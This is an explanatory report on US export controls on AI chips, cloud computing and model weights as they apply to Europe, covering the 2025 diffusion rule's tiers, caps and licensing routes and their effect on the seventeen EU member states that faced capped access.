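# US AI export policy toward Europe, from the 2025 diffusion rule to full-stack export packages

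## How US export controls reach AI chips and models in Europe

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. The United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, with China as the main target. In January 2025 the Biden administration, in its last days, issued a rule that would have capped how many of these chips 17 of the 27 EU member states could buy. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 and then began to promote exports of complete American AI systems to allies. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two leading AI models for 18 days. The restrictions rest on one body of law, which can apply to a chip in Europe even if the chip has never been in the United States.

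### Who decides, and what a license is

The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. BIS can move fast. The act allows it to change controls without asking the public first, a power it invoked in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on November 16, 2026 and took effect three days later, with comments due only afterwards. (That rule writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because an executive order prescribes the term.)

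Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review license applications submitted to BIS and object to them. Some departments also run their own export controls. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, mentions the State Department's controls on weapons, the Treasury's sanctions and the Energy Department's controls on nuclear technology. An item that the EAR allows to be exported may therefore still be restricted under another regime. Other offices also write some of the rules. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the November 2026 rule. A European government with a complaint about chips may therefore need to persuade an office other than Commerce.

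A license is the bureau's permission to carry out a transaction that the EAR otherwise forbid. Most trade doesn't need one. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and what they will use it for. The seller finds the item's classification number on a control list (3A090 for the most powerful AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them) and checks it against the destination. If that combination requires a license, the seller looks for a license exception, which allows shipment without an application if the sale meets certain conditions. If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license. A sale that clears these steps can still need a license if the buyer is on a government blacklist or plans a prohibited use.

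BIS sets a review policy for each license requirement. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the application unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why the case is different. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. The review policy can matter as much as the requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which improved sellers' chances, although they still had to apply. Even under a presumption of approval, a sale to a buyer in an allied country requires an application and a wait, and officials can refuse it.

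BIS can also send a single company what trade lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. This power is central to the June 2026 episode. BIS (2008) clarified that once it has told a party that a license is necessary under its end-use and end-user controls, the party may not proceed even with a shipment already in transit.

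### How far the regulations reach

An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a particular movement of the item needs a license is a separate question, and many items subject to the EAR move without one.

Jurisdiction begins with everything on US soil and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. Resale does not wash it off: under the bureau's reexport guidance, a US-made item stays subject to the EAR however many times it changes hands. The regulations then attach to several kinds of movement:

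- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also counts as an export the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, a "deemed export". If a Californian laboratory gives controlled source code to a Romanian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Romania. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.
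- A **reexport** is a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* has a "deemed" version too, for the release of technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another.
- A **transfer within a country** is, in BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, a change of end user or end use. The item need not move at all.

Products made abroad can also fall under the EAR by two routes. Under the first, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some sensitive items, Part 734 sets no minimum, so any amount of controlled US content is enough. Content is controlled if it would itself need a license for the product's destination. US-made chips in a European server therefore don't count as controlled content when the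 server is shipped to a country for which those chips need no license.

The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how an item was made, and it matters more for AI chips because so much of their production takes place in Taiwan. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), a law firm's advisory, explains that BIS can regulate a foreign-made item if its production involved certain technology, software or equipment that is itself subject to the EAR. The rule applies only if the item meets two tests. A chip meets the product test if it is the immediate result of using specified US technology or software, or if it was made in a factory with US-derived equipment that is essential to production. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) counts testing machines as essential. The destination test depends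 on where the chip is going and to whom.

Almost all leading chips meet the product test. The law firm Gibson Dunn observed in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that most advanced chips made anywhere in the world still depend on some US software or technology, or on items produced with them. The destination test therefore decides whether a European purchase comes under US jurisdiction, and BIS has rewritten that test.

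### One chip from Taiwan to Poland

If a top-class Nvidia chip made in Taiwan had been sold in 2024 to a data center company in Germany and later moved to that company's site in Poland, the rules in force would have been those that grew out of the October 2022 controls. That month, BIS restricted advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as it recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). According to Gibson Dunn, the aim was to deny China the parts of the semiconductor supply chain in which the United States and its allies were well ahead: the chips themselves, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines and the design software. US officials were worried about China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance, the firm writes. In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits on both what China could buy and what it could make.

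These controls were not aimed at Germany or Poland. In November 2024, the destination test for advanced chips in BIS's foreign direct product rules, *§ 734.9*, covered countries on US lists for national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, with some partners excepted. It also covered companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. The chip on its way from Taiwan to a German-owned company did not meet that test, so this rule did not apply to it. If it had passed through a warehouse in California, it would have been subject to the EAR, like everything else there, but would still have needed no license for Germany. The same was true of ordinary purchases across the EU.

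In January 2025 BIS removed the destination limits from its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. As the law firm Covington explained, a chip that met the product test was then subject to the EAR wherever it was going. BIS also added a worldwide license requirement, with easy terms for a group of close allies that included Germany but not Poland. It never enforced this scheme, and in November 2026 it formally removed the worldwide license requirement from the regulations. BIS rescinded most of the 2025 rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this a major development.

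Today the same chip is under US jurisdiction when it leaves the Taiwanese factory. Flying it to Germany is a reexport, even though it was never exported from the United States, because the definition covers any shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Trucking it to Poland is a second reexport. If the company then sells the chip to a nearby Polish firm, that is a transfer within a country. None of these steps needs a license, as long as no buyer is Chinese-owned or blacklisted and nobody intends a prohibited use.

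A forbidden use can begin after the chip is installed. Suppose the Polish data center starts renting computing power to a company headquartered in China. Since November 2026, this has required a license once the volume exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. Morrison Foerster points out that the control applies to such a change of use after the original sale and binds whoever holds the chip by then, even if they had no part in that sale.

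An ordinary chip sold from Taiwan to a German buyer needs no BIS license today, and it needed none in 2024. But to stop the sale in 2024, BIS would first have had to extend its jurisdiction, whereas now it only has to add a license requirement. The November 2026 rule makes that simpler. It names five countries outside the old lists, none of them in Europe, for which advanced chips need a license because buyers might pass them on (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It also lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

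Gibson Dunn thinks BIS has arguably stretched its foreign direct product rules well past its ability to enforce them abroad. But if a German company violates them, BIS can deny it any further US exports without going through a German court. For a company that relies on Nvidia chips, that threat probably matters more than a fine.

### Chips, cloud and models

A European user can depend on the United States for AI at three layers, and the law treats each differently. Export controls apply most naturally to the bottom layer, chips, because they are physical goods that someone has to ship across a border.

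In cloud computing, a customer rents time on chips that someone else owns, and only data crosses a border. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power in this way is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Poland. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap but does not quite abandon the old opinion, since the license requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chips that supply the service. European cloud customers are exposed indirectly, because if a provider cannot get chips into its European data centers, there is less computing power to rent, even if renting it is legal.

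The top layer is the models. A trained model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Some developers publish the weights. Published software and information are outside the EAR under Part 734, so Europeans who have downloaded an open model can keep it. Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and users send questions and receive answers. The 2025 rule created a classification number for the most advanced closed weights, the first control of its kind, and BIS deleted that number in November 2026.

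Europeans who use closed-weight models remotely never receive the weights. BIS has also taken a permissive view of this kind of use. Wiley Rein describes several advisory opinions in which BIS found no export when a company hosted software on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. On that reading, a designer in Lyon who uses an American chatbot imports nothing that the EAR control. Until the order of June 2026, European businesses had some reason to consider hosted models the legally safest layer.

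### Cutoff risk

Cutoff risk is the chance that the US government caps, delays, conditions or ends a foreign user's access to American AI chips, cloud services or models. It doesn't cover a company's decision to raise prices or leave the European market, which may do just as much harm but has nothing to do with export law. A government decision can create cutoff risk without being hostile to Europe. The 2025 diffusion rule, for example, was meant to stop chips from leaking to China through third countries, but it would also have limited Poland's supply of chips.

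A cap lets buyers get what they want up to a set quantity. Above that, they face refusal or a much harder procedure, as most countries would have under the 2025 rule. Caps hurt most where demand is growing, because a limit that looks generous when adopted can restrict purchases two years later.

Any license requirement causes delay, even one with a presumption of approval. A data center developer has usually committed to land, power and loans before the chips arrive, so a six-month delay is expensive even if approval was never in doubt. A letter from BIS that stops a shipment in transit has the same effect with less warning. Officials can choose to limit the disruption, as in the November 2026 rule, which gives some shipments already under way 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

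A condition allows access in return for something. The Polish data center above may have its chips as long as it monitors whom it rents them to. Other conditions could concern security measures, reports to BIS or the origin of the operator's other equipment. Users are most likely to accept this form of control without seeing it as a loss, because nothing stops working. But they give up some freedom to choose customers and suppliers, and the US government can ask them to give up more later.

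Termination ends access altogether, but how quickly it takes effect depends on whether the customer uses chips, cloud services or hosted models. Chips already installed in Germany keep working after a ban, although their owner can no longer replace them or add more. A cloud customer loses the service when the provider closes the account, and may need weeks to move data and software elsewhere. Users of a hosted model have nothing in Europe to keep running, and can lose access within minutes of the developer receiving an order.

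## How the January 2025 rule rationed chips and model weights

The diffusion rule would have limited Europe's access mainly through caps and conditions. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came out and took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. They never had to, because BIS dropped the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule's text still shows in detail how the US government would divide AI computing power among friendly countries if it chose to.

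### What BIS wanted to prevent

BIS imposed its earlier chip controls because it judged that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services could do harm with even small numbers of advanced chips. Its January 2025 rule addressed large numbers of chips going to any country. BIS was worried by press reports, which it found credible, that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips could be sent without a license. It also worried that the most advanced AI models might soon help people without expert training build biological or chemical weapons, or help governments carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS therefore wanted the clusters that train such models to be in countries with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and finished American models to leave the United States only under tight security.

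Controls on chips and weights suit this aim because of how developers build models. They write a model's architecture in code, then feed it data and gradually adjust its weights, which takes thousands of chips and several months for a leading model. Competitors can often copy or reconstruct the architecture, but they can't produce comparable weights without a comparable cluster. However, a thief who obtains the weights can copy them in moments.

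BIS also wanted American companies to stay in the lead, and a ban on exports would have worked against that. It reasoned that US developers might need large clusters abroad and might have to store models near their foreign customers. It also expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss. So it tried to slow the spread of the largest clusters without stopping it. The delay was also meant to give governments time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest weights and largest clusters spread around the world.

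### One license requirement, three tiers

The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and somewhat slower chips with high computing power for their area. BIS relaxed the requirement to very different degrees for three groups of countries, commonly called tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: ten EU members and Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion and whose companies, it thought, would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could use a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The company that would own the chips signed a certification once, and suppliers could then ship it as many as it wanted. The buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on to companies headquartered outside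 tier 1, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. Suppliers had to send BIS the certification only for buyers whose orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

This exception applied only if both the buyer's headquarters and the data center were in tier 1. A Polish company's data center in Berlin would not have qualified, and neither would a German company's data center in Warsaw.

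Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for their companies' subsidiaries abroad.

All other countries were in tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that this put Israel, India and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. In Gibson Dunn's reading, the US believed that none of these countries' governments had yet adopted controls on AI chips like those of the United States and its closest partners.

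The rule exempted some chips from rationing. Private companies in tiers 1 and 2 could receive chips for development, production or storage, as long as nobody trained a model on them. BIS added this exception to protect supply chains, which run through many tier 2 countries. Chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as high-end gaming cards, could also go to tier 2 without a license.

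### How many chips the cap allowed

For data center chips, each tier 2 country received an allocation for the three years from 2025 to 2027. A limit counted in chips would have become looser with every new generation, but BIS set this one in units of computing power, at 790 million TPP. An H100 carries out just over 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the conversion is:

- TPP of one H100: 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830
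- Country allocation: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but multiplying the 8-bit figure, 1,979, by 8 gives the same TPP.

Every country had the same allocation, so Iceland could have bought as many chips as India. BIS would have approved applications until a country's allocation was full, then refused the rest. Chips from before 2025 did not count toward the allocation, and a chip that broke or left the country could be replaced. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses generally lasted one year, which made it hard to reserve part of the allocation for later. Because the system was first come, first served, CSIS expected governments to decide which national projects got the chips.

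In early 2025, the allocation of 49,900 H100s was still large. CSIS estimated that the chips would cost about $1.25 billion and compared them with the roughly 25,000 older, slower chips that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. A country that ran all 49,900 H100s in one cluster at 40 percent of their peak speed could have carried out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. BIS used that number of operations in the same rule as its threshold for the most advanced models.

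The cap would have become tighter over time because the allocation stayed fixed while clusters elsewhere grew. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, or triples in about three. At that pace, a tier 1 company could have tripled its computing power over the life of the cap just by replacing its chips one for one. CSIS calculated that the cap would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. Fewer chips did not mean less computing power, because 13,200 GB300s have the same TPP as 49,900 H100s.

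### Ways to get more

The country allocation was the default for buyers who applied for ordinary licenses. The table compares it with the other allowances open to tier 2. It uses about 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 60,000 for a GB300, values inferred from CSIS's conversions.

| Allowance | Million TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
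| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation doubled by a government agreement | 1,580 | 99,800 | 44,000 | 26,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 | 71,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 | 84,000 |

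Small orders needed no license. A university or start-up could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year directly from an exporter, after certifying that it had not used up its allowance. The exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of roughly 200 H100s or more. Subsidiaries shared their ultimate parent's allowance, so a company could not increase it by setting up new ones. According to CSIS, these purchases did not count toward the country allocation. Thirty separate buyers using their full allowances could therefore have imported as many chips in one year as the country allocation permitted in three, although chips spread among thirty owners would be of little use for training a leading model.

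A government could also raise its country's allocation by up to 100 percent by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's summary, puts the doubled allocation at roughly 100,000 high-end chips. BIS listed no countries with such an agreement when it issued the rule. Companies could try to start the process by giving BIS the names of officials to contact in their own government.

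For a data center operator with large plans, the more important route was to become a national validated end user. BIS would approve the operator in advance for one country, and suppliers could then ship to it without a license for each sale, up to a cap that rose over time. The caps are all multiples of 15,825, which suggests that officials started from round numbers of H100s: 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS said it set the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require.

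Each validated operator had its own cap in each country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an operator's chips stopped counting against the host country's allocation once the operator was validated. Three validated operators in one tier 2 country could have had 960,000 H100 equivalents between them by 2027, nearly twenty times the country allocation of 49,900. A country could therefore far exceed its allocation, provided the additional chips went into data centers that BIS had vetted and could inspect.

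In return, operators had to accept the conditions set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI laws. They had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, have no windows in their server rooms, and use either patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They had to show that they no longer depended on Chinese companies for advanced chips or networking equipment. They also had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers and prove that they could check whether the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Validated operators needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a tier 2 country, regardless of the size of their cluster.

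The regulation was inconsistent about the role of the operator's home government. Under one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before approving an operator, but the guidelines at the end required an arrangement between the two governments. The guidelines also allowed BIS to revoke the operator's status if either government withdrew, so an operator that had followed every rule could have lost its supply of new chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

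### Where large cloud companies could build

Companies headquartered in tier 1 could apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval would have let them build data centers anywhere except tier 3, while a national validated end user needed a new approval for every country. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. After that, the company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. It accepted most of the same security conditions, and three limits on where it put its computing power:

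- US companies had to keep at least 50 percent of it in the United States.
- No company could put more than 25 percent outside tier 1.
- No company could put more than 7 percent in any single country outside tier 1.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed the other 500,000 abroad, but no more than 250,000 in tier 2 countries and no more than 70,000 in any one of them. The rest would have had to go to allies in tier 1. A French cloud company with 100,000 H100 equivalents could have kept all of them in France, since the 50 percent limit applied only to US companies, but it could have put only 7,000 in Poland, a tier 2 country.

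Percentage limits favor big companies. The American company's 70,000 H100 equivalents in Poland would have exceeded Poland's country allocation but would not have counted toward it. A tier 1 company with 20,000 H100 equivalents could have placed 1,400 there under its universal approval, fewer than a single Polish buyer could import each year as a small order.

The limits would have changed little for most large companies at first. CSIS, using data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters in tier 1. Oracle was an exception because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7 percent limit. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for telling companies where to locate their computing power, although it saw a parallel in Commerce's efforts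 to bring chip factories to the United States.

### The control on closed model weights

The rule also required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. CSIS describes this as ten times the training computation of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. BIS used training operations as a proxy for ability because, for a given design, more computation tends to produce a better model. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

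BIS explained the counting with a simple network of N weights. For each piece of training data, the network first produces an output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. With D pieces of data, the total is:

- Training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 34 trillion word fragments, would therefore have been just above the threshold. Later fine-tuning also counted toward it. BIS tried to stop developers from getting around the limit by training one model and using its output to teach a second with fewer operations. If a single closed model had generated the unpublished data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and training the closed model.

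The threshold could rise without any action by BIS, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. It did so on the reasoning that nobody would steal weights if they could download equally good ones for free. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open model, so a strong release from a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from the control.

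Open weights needed no license. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the moment. Small research groups and companies could build on open models, and outside experts could examine them for dangers. Developers who adapted an open model also stayed exempt unless the extra training used more than 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whichever was higher.

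The tiers also applied to closed weights above the threshold. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could receive the weights under the same license exception as chips, and could store them in tier 2 countries if the data center met the security conditions. Companies headquartered elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. An American developer could have run its best model on its own servers in Warsaw, but it would have needed a license to give a Polish company a copy, and BIS would normally have refused one.

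The security conditions were meant to stop slow theft of model weights as well as break-ins. Developers had to review every connection through which weights might leak and limit how much data could flow out. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, it had to be a narrow interface built for a defined purpose, such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. BIS imposed no new limits on access through applications or programming interfaces, so ordinary users would not have noticed the conditions, and the Polish company could still have used the model remotely.

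BIS also claimed jurisdiction over model weights that foreign developers had trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, a closed model above the threshold was subject to the EAR if its developer had trained it on chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. Later fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips did not remove it from US jurisdiction. A French laboratory that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have supplied the weights to a German company under the license exception, but it would have needed a license from Washington, with a presumption of denial, to supply them to an Indian company.

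Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking", since few closed models would have escaped it. The firm warned that foreign developers might not know about it, and that it was unclear whether those who did would submit to US licensing. Chips pass through a few manufacturers that BIS can pressure, but a laboratory in Paris can send model weights to India without involving an American company.

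### Would buyers have turned to American clouds or looked elsewhere?

The caps might have steered much of tier 2 toward American cloud companies without requiring anyone to use them. CSIS argued that a tier 2 operator with loans to repay could not afford to leave its racks empty while four US departments reviewed its application. It would probably lease the building to a tier 1 cloud company that already had universal approval and could install chips immediately. Local customers would then build their software around that company's tools, and moving would become more expensive each year. Operators that sought their own approval had to give up Chinese equipment. Gibson Dunn expected such requirements to draw tier 2 countries toward US technology and standards over time.

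The 7 percent limit would have worked against this in the countries with the largest plans. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and American companies could have filled only part of that space. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they had needed a license for any advanced chip and under the rule could have placed small orders without one.

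The case against the caps is that governments, given time to prepare, might have looked for alternatives to American chips. CSIS predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would resent their treatment, and that wealthier countries in tier 2 would not accept staying one generation behind permanently. CSIS did not expect them to turn to China at once, because China had too few chips to sell. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would have made 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2025, while American laboratories and cloud companies would have deployed 14.3 million much faster ones in the United States alone. CSIS thought it more likely that some countries would pool their money to develop modest chips of their own, good enough for many industrial uses.

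A country short of chips could get around the shortage more quickly by adapting an open model that someone else had already trained, and CSIS noted that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were offering good ones. The rule also gave developers in tier 2 a reason to publish their models' weights, because publication took the weights out of US jurisdiction. This might not have helped much with the very largest models. A developer without enough chips would have had to rent them from a cloud company, which might have refused the job to avoid legal risk, because the developer could not prove before training began that it would publish the weights.

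The two predictions are compatible, since a country can depend on American clouds for some years while it works on an alternative. CSIS thought the rule could remain effective only as long as compliance cost less than switching, alternative chips remained inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington feared. Nobody can check this against actual purchases, because BIS never enforced the caps. CSIS had thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

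## What the rule meant for seventeen EU member states

Ten EU members were in tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. According to the European Parliament's debate briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the other seventeen were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal, along with the thirteen countries that have joined the EU since 2004: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Outside the EU, Norway was in tier 1 and Switzerland in tier 2.

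### The position of Cyprus

Parliament correctly counted Cyprus among the seventeen member states with capped access, but one law firm's summary of the rule listed it with the arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS would have refused almost everything. The confusion arose because Cyprus had only recently left that group. BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, country group D:5, follows a State Department list, on which Cyprus's entry was suspended from October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024. *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) removed Cyprus from BIS's list with effect from May 30, 2024. The State Department published another rule on Cyprus, *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), three days before the suspension was due to end. Cyprus was still absent from group D:5 in the November 1, 2024 version of BIS's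 *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the last before the diffusion rule came out, so it was in tier 2.

Cyprus's place in tier 2 was less secure than Poland's, because the State Department had only suspended its embargo listing, not abolished it. A later suspension ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, according to Learn Export Compliance's *ITAR, EAR, and OFAC Recent Developments*. Where the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. If the department had let a suspension lapse, Cyprus would have dropped into tier 3 without any change to the chip rule, and companies based there would have faced a presumption of denial wherever their data centers were.

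### Why the line ran where it did

BIS's two criteria for tier 1 were government measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to serve shared security interests. In its discussion of model weights, BIS described the second criterion differently, as an ecosystem for uses with significant economic benefits. It gave no country-by-country findings and did not explain any of the exclusions. The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) called the classification unclear and the omission of many EU countries, Israel and Switzerland questionable.

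BIS's other lists give little support for the first criterion's suggestion that the seventeen had weaker export controls than the ten. Its country table records membership in four international groups that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive goods, missile technology, chemical and biological materials, and nuclear supplies. Eight of the seventeen (Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland and Portugal) belong to all four, as do Switzerland and all ten EU members in tier 1. Taiwan was also in tier 1, but it appears in only one of the table's six columns.

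For exports of encryption products, BIS gives favorable treatment to all 27 EU members and Switzerland, but not to South Korea or Taiwan. Since March 2022 it has also exempted a list of countries from certain license requirements in its embargo rules. The copy of this list published by CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, shows that Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia and Estonia have the same full exemption as Belgium and Denmark. BIS is unlikely to have granted that exemption to governments whose export controls it considered worthless.

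These lists mostly reflect laws and commitments, however, and a government can have a good law that few officials enforce. CSIS inferred that Washington also applied an unofficial "secondary filter". It wanted partners whose reexport controls and enforcement resembled its own, and it doubted the capacity or rigor of some otherwise dependable allies. In this reading, Washington regarded some close partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. That is consistent with BIS's first criterion, which concerned measures that governments had put in place. But CSIS offered no evidence about enforcement in individual countries, and its reading explains Austria and Luxembourg less well than it might explain newer members. CSIS suggested that Switzerland was excluded because of its neutrality, but Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in tier 1.

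The second criterion allows another explanation. Davies's Euronews article *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have* quoted Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the China-focused think tank MERICS, who found the selection "baffling". Hmaidi guessed that BIS had left out countries with less developed AI industries, but thought this a short-sighted way to choose. It could explain why BIS treated Portugal differently from France.

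The rule does not mention Chinese investment as a criterion for countries, so it is also only a guess that BIS marked countries down for it. BIS dealt with Chinese influence company by company. It kept its presumption of denial for any business with a Chinese ultimate parent, even one in Germany, and required applicants for validated end user status to disclose dealings with the governments and militaries of arms-embargoed countries. Chinese investment might still have affected how officials judged a country's diversion risk, but nothing in the rule shows that it did.

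CSIS's explanation is therefore the closest to the reasons BIS gave, and AI development is a plausible second factor. Neither is specific enough to show why any one country failed to qualify.

BIS did not use NATO membership as a criterion. Fourteen of the seventeen are NATO members, all but Austria, Cyprus and Malta, while tier 1 included Ireland, which is not. BIS was trying to stop chips from leaking to China, and a country with a strong army may still have too few investigators to trace a resold server. Among Poland's supporters, however, Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, told Davies that the country had become the security anchor of Eastern Europe through its part in NATO's support for Ukraine.

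Eitel also pointed out that US regulations would make it easy to move a country to another tier if the political will existed. He thought the Trump administration might refuse to raise a country's cap until that country met its NATO spending commitments. Hmaidi doubted that Trump would use the chip rules to extract concessions on how Europe regulates US technology companies, because tariffs would be easier to use for that and officials who saw the rules as a matter of national security would not want to trade them away.

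### Moving chips across an open border

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks. Davies asked what would have happened if a company had ordered chips in Germany and then wanted to move them to Austria. US law would have treated the move as a reexport, even if the company kept the chips for its own use, and the exception for tier 1 would not have covered a data center in Austria. The company would have needed US permission, and an Austrian permit would not have replaced it. A small shipment might have qualified for the small-order exception, which covered reexports sent directly to the final owner but not sales through distributors.

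The rule weakened BIS's own protection against diversion because it divided an area without internal customs checks. BIS would have had to rely on the buyer's signed promise not to send the chips to anyone outside tier 1, and for buyers with smaller orders it would not have had a copy. Its main sanction was to cut off future supplies, which might have deterred a large cloud company more than a dealer selling a few used servers. Members of the European Parliament argued that dividing member states into tiers posed a significant challenge to how the single market functions.

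A company's purchases depended on where it had its headquarters as well as where it put the chips. For orders too large for the small-order exception, the main possibilities were:

| Headquarters | Data center | How the company could buy chips |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | One signed certification, no limit on quantity |
| Germany | Poland | A license, or approval as a universal or national validated end user |
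| Poland | Germany | A license, or approval as a national validated end user |
| Poland | Poland | A license within Poland's allocation, or approval as a national validated end user |

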